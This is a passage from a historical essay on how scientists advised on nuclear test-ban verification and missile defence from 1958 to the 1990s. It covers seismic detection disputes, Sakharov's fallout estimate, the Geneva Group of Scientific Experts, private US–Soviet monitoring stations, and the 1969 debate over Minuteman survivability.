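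The Soviet experts first argued that a cavity would make no difference to the signal, or might even strengthen it. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets later admitted that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Small British experiments with TNT had supported the theory. American chemical explosions in 1960 also supported it, though they reduced the signal by a factor of less than 300.

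The Soviet doubts about engineering were better founded. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a test of only 0.1 kilotons, and expected to build it in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction, even though they had no need to hide the work.

Bethe also reported unwelcome findings about the test moratorium, which the three nuclear powers had observed from late 1958. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961 with a huge series of tests, and Bethe chaired the panel that assessed them. The panel concluded that Soviet designers had made sizable gains and had done much of the preparatory research during the moratorium, which opponents of a ban could readily use in their arguments.

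### Why the experts split by nationality

The technical talks resumed in November 1959 as Technical Working Group 2. The American scientists had instructions to update the 1958 estimates using the new data. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and tried to preserve it because a treaty depended on it.

The delegations argued about almost everything that went into the estimates. The Soviets rejected the American seismographs because they did not meet the 1958 specifications. Fisk answered that no existing instrument did, including the Soviet ones. The delegations also disagreed about readings from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the tests, where signals arrive weak because a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves out. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave these readings out, but Romney insisted on using all the valid data. For Blanca, a test of about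 20 kilotons, the Soviet method gave an average magnitude of 5.1 and the American method 4.8.

These choices led each side to a different formula for converting yield into magnitude. The table compares their results with measurements from later decades.

| Source of the formula | Magnitude at 1 kiloton | Magnitude at 5 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959 | 3.65 | 4.35 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | 4.20 | 4.67 |
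| Later data for wet volcanic rock in Nevada (published 1981) | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Later data for the main Soviet test site (published 1992) | 4.45 | 4.97 |

A difference of half a unit of magnitude greatly changed the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for a bomb. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviets first put the number at 7,400 and then at 3,000. The two sides could not agree on a joint conclusion, so their report had one annex of agreed improvements and three giving the separate Soviet, British and American views.

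Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality completely. No Soviet expert defended the American seismograph, and no American criticised it.

This pattern could mean that the experts were biased, but they were not simply favouring the policies they preferred. If they had been, Bethe should have leaned toward the optimistic Soviet reading of the data, and he did not. Honest uncertainty cannot explain the whole pattern either, because at least a few experts should then have agreed with the other side. Belonging to a delegation probably mattered, perhaps because of the instructions or a reluctance to contradict colleagues in public. The two sides may also have weighed inductive risk differently, since American officials worried most about missing a test and Soviet officials about foreign inspectors. Barth found no evidence that the scientists on either side disbelieved their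 own arguments.

The later measurements in the table suggest that both delegations were mildly biased. If the magnitude scales are comparable, the true figure for 1 kiloton in Nevada was almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet estimates, so each side had erred by about the same amount, in the direction that suited its government. At the later Soviet test site, though, a bomb of the same size gave a stronger signal than even the Soviet formula predicted, which would have made cheating there easier to detect.

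Richards and Zavales show that Romney made three errors in his 1959 testimony, all of which made a ban look harder to police. He overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated the sensitivity of the network, and thought that a given magnitude meant a larger bomb than it did. Three independent errors would all favor that conclusion by chance about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of bias.

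Both sides also changed their minds when they had plenty of data. In 1958 three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of sound waves from nuclear tests. They showed that instruments would detect the waves only at much shorter ranges than the Soviets had claimed, and the Soviets accepted nearly all of the three scientists' text. In 1962 new American research cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. In the 1959 dispute, by contrast, only two of the Hardtack explosions had given data good enough to judge the network, so national loyalties could more easily influence the scientists' judgments.

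The President's Science Advisory Committee lost some of its early hope that better technology would produce an agreement. In July 1960, as Wang recounts, its members told Eisenhower that the United States would "have to make a purely political decision" about a test ban. Even allies could agree on the facts and still disagree about policy. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, American officials expected Britain in March 1962 to use a joint technical report to argue for relying more on each country's own detection systems, but they did not think the report's conclusions weakened the case for international control.

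### Sakharov's estimate of the harm from fallout

The case against atmospheric tests did not depend on seismology. In June 1958, just before the Geneva experts met, a Soviet journal published Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*. Teller had been promoting "clean" hydrogen bombs that would produce little fallout. Sakharov pointed out that neutrons from any hydrogen bomb turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that enters all living tissue and takes thousands of years to decay. He estimated the harm from a 1-megaton explosion in four steps:

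1. The carbon-14 would deliver a dose of 0.00075 roentgens, added up over thousands of years.
2. A dose of 1 roentgen would cause a hereditary disease in one person in 10,000. In a future population of 30 billion, this meant about 2,200 cases.
3. Cancer and other effects would triple the number, to 6,600.
4. Radioactive strontium and caesium would add about half as many again, for a total of about 10,000.

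Sakharov's estimate of 10,000 victims per megaton included illnesses as well as deaths, though people sometimes cite it as deaths alone. He put the total yield of all tests up to that time at 50 megatons, which implied 500,000 victims.

The calculation assumes that radiation has no safe threshold, so a tiny dose to billions of people does as much total harm as a larger dose to fewer. The risk to any one person was minute. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) estimates that the carbon-14 from 50 megatons would at first cause about 40 serious cases a year in the population of 30 billion that Sakharov assumed. Teller argued that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both could be right, because Teller was comparing risks to an individual and Sakharov was adding up victims over 8,000 years.

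Sakharov thought those victims mattered morally because future generations could not defend themselves. Nobody could prove that a test had caused a particular death, so the crime would also go unpunished. These were moral judgements, but he stated his assumptions clearly enough for readers to substitute their own.

Sakharov's estimate has held up fairly well. Scaled to the 440 megatons that countries eventually exploded in the atmosphere, his figure for carbon-14 comes to about 3 million serious health effects. Using newer figures for doses and risks, von Hippel gets 1.3 to 5.2 million. The estimates agree partly because two of Sakharov's errors cancelled out. He assumed a future population three times as large as the United Nations scientific committee on radiation does, but he underestimated the cancer risk.

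When Sakharov objected to the planned Soviet tests, Khrushchev told him that scientists were responsible only for designing the weapons and that political leaders would decide what to do with them. This was a crude way to separate advice from decisions, and it overlooked that Sakharov's objection was partly technical and that few people were better able to judge it.

Sakharov later had more success. When the negotiations stalled over inspections, he urged his government to accept a ban on tests everywhere except underground, and this time, von Hippel writes, the leadership listened. The evidence comes from Sakharov's memoirs. Eisenhower had already suggested a similar ban in April 1959, and Britain and the United States had proposed a draft treaty in August 1962, but Sakharov may have helped persuade his own government to accept the idea.

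### Pugwash and the sealed stations

Scientists from both sides could also talk privately at the Pugwash conferences, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded in 1957. Gronlund (2023) explains in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* that participants spoke as individuals and not for their governments, though some were also government advisers. They could suggest a compromise without committing anyone to it.

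At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". Sealing the stations could ease Western fears of falsified records, and automating them removed the need for foreign staff who might be spies. Within months, the Soviet government offered to accept three such stations on its territory and to let international personnel help install them.

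The Soviet Union hoped the boxes would make inspections unnecessary, but the United States wanted inspections as well. In private talks the Americans thought as few as seven boxes might be enough, while the Soviets would accept no more than three. The talks ended on 31 January 1963 without agreement.

Gronlund credits the Pugwash meetings with laying groundwork for the 1963 treaty. The personal contacts they created may have helped, but the treaty included no black boxes. Better instruments could reduce the number of unexplained tremors, yet proving that a tremor had been a bomb might still require drilling for radioactive material.

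### The inspection quota and the 1963 treaty

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It also proposed a fixed annual quota of inspections instead of inspecting every suspicious event. Inspectors would visit about 30 per cent of the unidentified events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and American officials thought this would be enough to deter cheating.

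The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that everyone also temporarily stopped smaller tests. Neither government knew how strict the limit was. A magnitude of 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. An early hint of the difference came that month, when the Soviets reported surprisingly strong signals from a large chemical explosion. Latter said he did not accept the report because it lacked confirming details.

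The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in 1961, but withdrew the offer when it decided that each country's own instruments were sufficient. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev again offered two or three, and Kennedy lowered his demand to between eight and ten. Soviet officials had long said that the number was a political matter and that inspections would help Western spies.

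Technical research might have closed most of this gap. By August 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Their 1960 standard of inspecting 30 per cent of such events would have required three to five visits, close to what Khrushchev was offering. But the United States had since dropped the magnitude threshold, so the treaty would also have banned smaller explosions, which resemble many more earthquakes. The number of inspections needed still depended on how small a secret test the United States was willing to risk missing.

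Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and wanted a larger majority. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. Seismologists were only just developing a better method of recognising explosions. They had noticed that when an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces much stronger waves along the surface. James Brune and his colleagues published evidence from more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in June 1963, too late to affect the negotiations.

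A treaty that left out underground tests needed no foreign inspectors and still dealt with the fallout that had caused the protests. It also suited the weapons laboratories. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* lists the ability to continue developing weapons entirely through underground tests among the American considerations. In July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban without a moratorium on underground testing. The American negotiators in Moscow tried once more for a comprehensive ban. They had only one seismologist with them, Frank Press, and their hosts said that the Soviet seismologists were all away or unavailable.

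The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contained no arrangements for verification, and each country relied on its own instruments. Wang writes that most historians think the missile crisis did more to produce the treaty than any technical advance. The scientists' work still had some influence, and Panofsky believed that the ban on tests in space depended heavily on the technical talks he had led in 1959.

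Bethe supported the treaty as a useful first step. Teller told senators that by ratifying it they would have "given away the future safety of this country". The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the government kept up an extensive programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, later wrote that the Chiefs' support had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

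## Seismologists inside and outside government, 1976–1996

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. A ban on those tests still depended on telling small buried explosions from earthquakes, and over the next three decades seismologists tried to make this possible in two very different ways. From 1976, governments sent experts to a technical committee in Geneva, which met for twenty years and avoided nearly all political questions. In 1986, a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences bypassed the negotiators and made their own agreement. Within two months, American seismologists were setting up instruments around the main Soviet test site.

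### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists knew much more by the late 1960s than they had at Geneva in 1958. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) summarises a 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. The seismologists thought instruments could easily detect explosions of 10 kilotons or more anywhere in the world, and explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons in most regions. Explosions below 1 kiloton were difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled them in a cavity. They estimated that 50 to 100 good stations could monitor the whole planet.

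Governments still disagreed about whether anyone could verify a full ban. Their experts sometimes met at the disarmament conference in Geneva to present papers. After a meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at a Swedish defence institute, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one in April 1976. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019), it hoped to make at least partial progress while the larger dispute continued. The conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July.

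The group's task was to specify an international monitoring system made up of a network of existing and planned seismic stations, links for sending the data, and centres to process it. The group was not asked whether countries should stop testing. According to its third report (Conference on Disarmament 1984), the system was meant to "assist States in their national verification" of a ban. Governments appointed the members, and every report needed unanimous agreement. By 1984, experts from 30 countries had taken part, including China as an observer.

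### What governments kept for themselves

The Canadian seismologist P. W. Basham wrote a confidential account of the group's second session for his government. His *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (1977) shows that the members disagreed most about what the data centres should do. The Finnish and Norwegian experts seemed to imagine one powerful centre that would analyse all the data and verify the treaty by itself. Hal Thirlaway of Britain wanted little more than an office that located earthquakes and passed on whatever measurements it received. Canada suggested something in between, a centre that would screen out obvious earthquakes and collect the measurements that help to identify the rest, while each country decided for itself which events were explosions.

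The Soviet expert made clear that if one of the centres were on Soviet territory, identification would be done by national means. Basham was sure the United States would also insist on national decisions, and described the British position as similar. The Swedes conceded the point in private, but in formal statements they pressed for the centres to collect as much identification data as possible.

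Governments also kept the group away from estimating the size, or yield, of explosions. At its first session in August 1976, some members, particularly the Americans, argued strongly against dealing with the subject, and it ended up in an appendix. Basham does not give their reasons. One possible reason is that an internationally agreed method of estimating yields would have let other countries judge whether the United States and the Soviet Union were keeping to the treaty they had signed in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons.

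Even ordinary data could be hard to get. The members needed to know how noisy the ground was at each station. John Filson, an American expert, was trying to get some Soviet recordings, and he suggested half-seriously that everybody send seismograms to Basham, who would measure the noise. The Soviet expert answered that this would be far too much work for Basham.

The Geneva group separated advice from decisions about as strictly as any body in this history, under limits set by the governments. This made unanimity easier, because the group seldom had to settle the kind of question that had divided the American and Soviet seismologists in 1959. In its 1984 report, the group did not update its estimate of the smallest events its network could detect, explaining that it lacked good data on noise at the stations and that only a full trial could give a proper answer. This was a sound scientific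 reason, but it left diplomats without the figure they most needed. The group also put summaries of national studies in appendices, where they could reflect individual countries' views without holding up the main report.

### Three trials

The group planned to exchange two kinds of data. A station would promptly send a short list of measurements, such as the wave's arrival time and size, for every seismic signal it detected. The list had eight entries for a weak event and 52 for a strong one. A country that found an event suspicious could ask for the full recording.

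In the first worldwide trial, in 1984, the stations sent only the short lists, mostly by telex over the network that weather services use. In the second, over six weeks in 1991, they also exchanged recordings, and four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the data. North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, date this trial to 1992, but Console and other members of the group date it to 1991. The four centres' lists of events were very hard to reconcile, and the experts concluded that a single centre would be better.

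Some countries had long objected to sending continuous recordings as they were made. North and Stead write that rapid political changes (presumably the end of the Cold War) removed those objections after the second trial. When the third trial began at full scale on 1 January 1995, it therefore used continuous data from over 50 stations and a single prototype centre in Arlington, where analysts published a daily list of events, at first within 48 hours. By February 2000 they had listed 99,212 events.

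Analysts at the centre rejected about half of the events its software proposed, and they added about a tenth of the events in the final lists themselves. In 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently and differed mainly over events near the limit of what the network could detect. A government that wanted to cheat would try to keep its tests in that range, so the analysts' judgement mattered most for these events, which had the weakest evidence.

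Negotiations for a comprehensive treaty ran in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, while the third trial was under way. The Conference on Disarmament instructed the negotiators to take the group's work into account. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who worked there, says the negotiators drew heavily on that work. The treaty's network also has stations that detect sound waves in the air and the oceans, and others that detect radioactive material. A permanent data centre in Vienna took over from the prototype in February 2000 and received the prototype's software in stages.

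The Vienna centre does roughly what Canada suggested in 1977. It measures the characteristics of each event and screens out those that look natural, but leaves member states to judge whether an event was an explosion. Ringdal and his co-authors contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose secretariat assesses possible violations itself.

Most of the people who have written this history belonged to the group. Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all twenty years, and its chairman, Dahlman, later led the working group on verification that prepared for the treaty, as the CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) records. But their claim to have designed the seismic network is well supported by the negotiators' instructions and the transfer of software. It would be harder to argue that the group brought the treaty about, because it submitted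 its first design in March 1978 and the negotiations that used its work began sixteen years later.

### A private agreement with the Soviet Academy

Three participants describe the private effort in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). The effort's central figure was Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1983, after President Ronald Reagan announced a plan for missile defences in space, Velikhov organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat to engage with American scientists. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, was his deputy and later his successor. The committee wrote an open letter to American scientists, and the reply from the Federation of American Scientists, chaired by Frank von Hippel,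 led to a series of visits in both directions.

In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a younger member of the Soviet leadership, on a trip to Britain. He became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. Reagan did not want to join the moratorium. Meanwhile, Charles Archambeau, an American specialist in detecting underground explosions, was designing a way to verify a moratorium at the request of the international organisation Parliamentarians for Global Action. He proposed clusters of seismic stations around both countries' test sites.

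Velikhov had a similar idea. At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn he proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, paid for by people worried about nuclear war. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Von Hippel offered to look for Western sponsors. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was working on his own plan, which he presented in May 1986 at a workshop Velikhov and von Hippel had organised in Moscow. He proposed that the council and the Soviet Academy jointly run stations around the test sites at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking his government's approval, then signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the council's chairman.

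The project needed permission from both governments. DeWind used his connections in the Reagan administration to speed up the permits for shipping seismometers to the Soviet Union and for building stations on federal land in Nevada. The Americans were outside experts, and they would have had nowhere to carry out their proposal without Velikhov, an insider adviser with access to the Soviet leader.

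### What the stations measured

Archambeau recruited Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, who assembled a team of American seismologists. They arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations with their Soviet colleagues. They measured background noise on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the test site, and placed the permanent instruments at the bottom of boreholes 100 metres deep, where surface noise was weaker. The Soviet government had been willing to accept three sealed, automatic stations in 1962 and 1963, but now it was letting Americans install and help run three.

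The team chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake seismologists normally use, because these help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Von Hippel and his co-authors give an example from a Norwegian array's recordings on 14 September 1979. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, the trace shows a distant earthquake. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, a tall, narrow spike from a nuclear test of only 0.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan stands out, so a tester could not have used the earthquake to hide the explosion.

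That example also shows that the private project did not discover high-frequency monitoring. The United States had paid for the Norwegian array, and American scientists helped to develop a smaller one for higher frequencies. Reagan sent a message of congratulation when it opened in 1985. His government supported research on verifying a test ban while refusing to join one, so better seismology was evidently not enough to change its policy.

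The new stations could supply the local measurements that the experts of 1959 had lacked. The joint team set off chemical explosions near both test sites to find out how well the ground there carried seismic waves. The Soviet moratorium lasted through 1986, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record in their first months.

### The votes in Congress

In August 1986, a month after the Americans reached Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have stopped American tests above 1 kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended one of the Moscow workshops, worked on the measure with Representative Edward Markey. Von Hippel and his co-authors say the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House.

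The timing fits, but it also suggests that the data had little to do with the vote, since the seismologists had barely begun to collect any. Members of Congress could see that the Soviet Union had let American scientists and their equipment near its main test site, which officials had for decades thought very unlikely. This was evidence about Soviet intentions, and it reached the public without a technical report. The paper makes a similar point, that demonstrations and visits attract much more public and government attention than papers do.

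Their account still calls for some caution, because they are crediting themselves and offer no evidence from the members who voted. The House had other reasons to act. About a million people had gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and by August 1986 the Soviet Union had not tested any for a year. Gorbachev's policy may also explain both the stations and the vote. In August 1986 the Soviet delegation in Geneva also submitted its own proposal for exchanging full seismic recordings, so Soviet behaviour was changing outside Velikhov's projects too.

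The House measure did not become law. Supporters of a moratorium needed six more years to win over the Senate, and President George H. W. Bush signed one into law in October 1992. The law also required the government to start negotiating a ban on all tests. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, in October 1990, and had dissolved. These events probably did far more than the stations to persuade the Senate, though the stations may have helped to keep the idea of a test ban respectable in the meantime. Von Hippel and his co-authors claim only to have helped, "along with many others".

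Gronlund makes a bolder claim about the 1974 treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons, writing that "the efforts of a few scientists were responsible for ratification". Neither country had ratified the treaty, because the Soviet Union wanted to measure explosions with distant seismometers and the United States wanted to lower a cable into a shaft near the bomb and record the shock wave. She credits von Hippel, Velikhov, Sagdeev and especially Cochran with proposing that each country carry out a test and let both teams measure it by both methods. The governments did this in 1988, and the tests showed that seismic measurement worked. The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

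The scientists may well have supplied the idea for the experiment, but two governments had to let foreign teams measure their nuclear tests. The final arrangements also kept the American method for some cases, so the experiment did not fully vindicate the seismologists. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran do not mention the experiment in their account.

### Checking official claims on site

Velikhov's openness sometimes helped the American government's case. In 1987 he arranged for a delegation that included Cochran's group and three members of the House to visit a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States said that it violated a 1972 treaty on missile defences. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, because it was not hardened against nearby nuclear explosions and its wavelength was too long for directing a battle against incoming missiles.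 But the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so the American complaint was correct. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later.

The scientists set out to test American officials' claim that inspectors could not distinguish nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intruding too far. The United States had given this reason for refusing to discuss limits on cruise missiles launched from ships. An American official gave a similar reason for leaving warheads out of the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Sagdeev wanted to know the greatest distance at which a detector could find a warhead on a ship.

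With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed the missile cruiser *Slava*, the flagship of the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, for one day, 5 July 1989. The crew loaded a nuclear-armed cruise missile into a launcher. A helicopter flew past with a neutron detector from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow strapped to its side, which picked up neutrons from the warhead as far as 70 metres away. The warhead emitted neutrons because it contained a little plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own. On board, Cochran and the physicist Steve Fetter measured the warhead's gamma rays with an American instrument, and Soviet physicists did the same with their own.

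The Black Sea experiment showed that a detector could find a real warhead on a real ship without anybody opening the missile, which disproved the broad claim that this was impossible. But it involved one warhead, in a known position, on a ship whose owner was cooperating. Inspectors would also need to be confident that a ship with no signal carried no warhead, which is much harder to establish. Shielding could weaken the signal, and a warhead that used only uranium would give off far fewer neutrons. The experiment also could not show whether navies would accept foreign helicopters at 70 metres, although Soviet physicists later said they had already flown the system over American ships.

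Sagdeev and von Hippel also led a joint study of how countries could verify the dismantling of warheads without revealing their designs. Congress ordered the Department of Energy to examine the question. In 1992 the department doubted that verified dismantling was worth much when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had made, though it did not dispute the scientists' technical approach. The objection was reasonable, and Fetter worked on an answer. Neutrons inside a reactor slowly change trace elements in its graphite, so a sample can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor has made. An American national laboratory tested the method and found it accurate, but no arms control agreement uses it yet.

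### Keeping weapons without testing them

The American government also wanted to know whether its warheads would stay reliable before it accepted a full ban. JASON, a group of mostly academic defence advisers, studied this in 1995. According to Gronlund, its members found no reason for the United States not to sign a permanent treaty, so long as it could withdraw if it needed a test to protect its "supreme national interest". She says the study strongly influenced President Bill Clinton's decision to sign in 1996.

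If her summary is accurate, the members of JASON went somewhat beyond the technical question, because the reliability of ageing warheads is only one of the grounds on which a senator might reject a treaty. The withdrawal clause also made the advice easier to give, because the advisers had to promise only that the United States could do without tests for now and could leave the treaty if that changed.

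The directors of the three American weapons laboratories testified to senators in October 1999, a few days before the vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They expressed confidence in the programme for maintaining warheads without tests, provided that Congress supported it fully, but they could not guarantee that it would always succeed, which no honest adviser could have done. Both supporters and opponents of the treaty could quote this testimony. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

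The National Research Council's 2012 study attached a similar condition about funding but left others to judge whether the treaty was in the national interest. Its advice was narrower than JASON's, at least in Gronlund's version, and more useful to a reader who had not yet decided about the treaty.

The condition about money was expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2015), the American government requested about $8.8 billion for the programme for 2016, up from $7.6 billion two years earlier, and $33 million for the international monitoring system, less than half a per cent of the programme's request. The laboratories would receive much of the larger sum, so their directors had an interest in saying that the weapons would last only with generous support. The directors may still have been right, but outsiders could not easily check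 because the details of the warheads are secret.

### The treaty and the accusations of secret tests

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. By September 2025, 187 countries had signed it and 178 had ratified it, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025). It has not entered into force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The nine countries include the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

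The monitoring network operates anyway, and by late 2021 the treaty's organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. Von Hippel and his co-authors write that no other nuclear-armed country has tested since 1998.

The American government disputes this. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of carrying out small nuclear tests. Von Hippel and his two co-authors say that, as of July 2026, the United States had provided no evidence of Russian tests and only ambiguous seismic evidence of possible Chinese ones. Their assessment is not conclusive, because all three have worked for a test ban for decades and they do not analyse the Chinese data in detail. The United States may also have secret evidence that it is unwilling to publish.

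The treaty's wording makes such accusations hard to resolve. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that the ban has no lower threshold, so even a tiny nuclear explosion would violate it. But no seismic network can detect explosions of every size, so the lack of a seismic signal can't rule out a small enough test.

In such disputes, the treaty lets one country ask another to explain a suspicious event. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) examines how governments could use or misuse this procedure, and urges them to agree on its purpose in advance. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which could find evidence that seismometers miss, but nobody can demand one until the treaty comes into force. The head of the treaty's secretariat may set up working groups of scientific experts, as Peace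 and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) notes.

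## Public disputes over missile defence

The dispute over missile defence was much more public than the arguments among seismologists who worked on a test ban, which took place mostly in committees and negotiations. In 1969 scientists with long experience of secret weapons work contradicted one another before the US Senate, and two years later a professional society publicly judged how some of them had behaved.

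An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. The interceptors of the 1960s could not get close enough to do this with ordinary explosives, so they carried nuclear warheads.

### From private advice to public opposition

For years, government advisers opposed missile defence in private. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a history of the campaign against one such system, they helped to stop Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, the two main proposals that followed Sputnik. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson brought together all the past and present White House science advisers and heads of Pentagon research. In *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972), the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty says the group considered whether a defence of the whole country against a Soviet attack would work, and whether to build one. They unanimously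 answered no to both questions, though a minority favoured a thin defence against China.

In September Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced Sentinel, a thin defence against China. The government did not publish its reasoning. Rathjens and Kaysen compared the decision with a later one by President George W. Bush. They thought both seemed motivated by election-year politics, because Johnson had reason to fear that the Republicans would attack him for building nothing.

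The president had heard his advisers and made the decision himself, as their separate roles required, but the public had heard neither their advice nor his reasons. Garwin and Bethe's March 1968 article in *Scientific American* gave many readers their first detailed account of the technical objections.

Most of the popular opposition began over the location of the interceptor sites. The Army planned to put 13 of its 17 sites near major cities. At the University of Washington, a critic named Mack found the exact locations by writing to local newspapers and city officials. He told his congressman in 1968 that at least seven of the first ten were very close to population centres. Scientists at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago gave talks and handed out fact sheets, and Gronlund writes that the Pentagon officials who came to brief residents met an angry and well-informed audience. None of the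 critics' work required a security clearance. The opposition also had little to do with whether the interceptors would work, since many residents did not want hydrogen bombs nearby.

Richard Nixon stopped work on Sentinel soon after taking office. On 14 March 1969 he announced Safeguard, which used much the same radars and interceptors to protect America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their underground silos. He conceded, as the critics had argued, that no available system could prevent a catastrophic number of deaths in American cities, and that trying to build one might look like preparation for an attack.

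Nixon's scientists seem to have heard about Safeguard after the public did. Garwin, then a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, wrote that the Pentagon's head of research brought the plan to the committee on 17 March, three days after the announcement, but later told senators he had discussed it with the committee beforehand. Garwin's letter appears in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of responses to the professional society's inquiry.

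By the summer almost every expert had taken a side. The opponents included Bethe, York, Panofsky and four former presidential science advisers. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, led a committee of supporters, and Albert Wohlstetter did much of its technical work. In August the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard, and the Vice President cast the deciding vote to keep it.

### How many missiles would survive

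The most famous quarrel of 1969 was over how many Minuteman missiles would be left after a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s. A silo can withstand a nuclear explosion unless the warhead lands within a certain distance, known as the lethal radius, which depends on the yield and on the strength of the silo. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a teaching text, gives the chance that one warhead destroys its target:

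kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50 per cent. If the lethal radius is 1.5 times the CEP, the exponent is 2.25 and the chance is about 79 per cent. The table assumes that the attacker sends two warheads to each silo, that each has an 80 per cent chance of working, and that one failure does not make the other more likely.

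| Lethal radius ÷ CEP | Chance that a working warhead destroys the silo | Chance after allowing for 80% reliability | Silos left after two warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 36% |
| 1.2 | 63% | 51% | about 24% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 63% | about 14% |
| 2.25 | 97% | 78% | about 5% |

In the first row, each warhead leaves the silo intact 60 per cent of the time, so 36 per cent of the silos survive both warheads (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Even with perfect accuracy, 4 per cent of the silos would survive, because both warheads would fail to work in one case out of 25.

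George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that at least 25 per cent of the Minuteman force would survive a Soviet attack. Wohlstetter and the Defense Department put the figure at 5 per cent. In the table, slightly less than doubling the accuracy of the warheads accounts for nearly all of that difference, and nobody in 1969 knew how accurate Soviet warheads would be in 1975.

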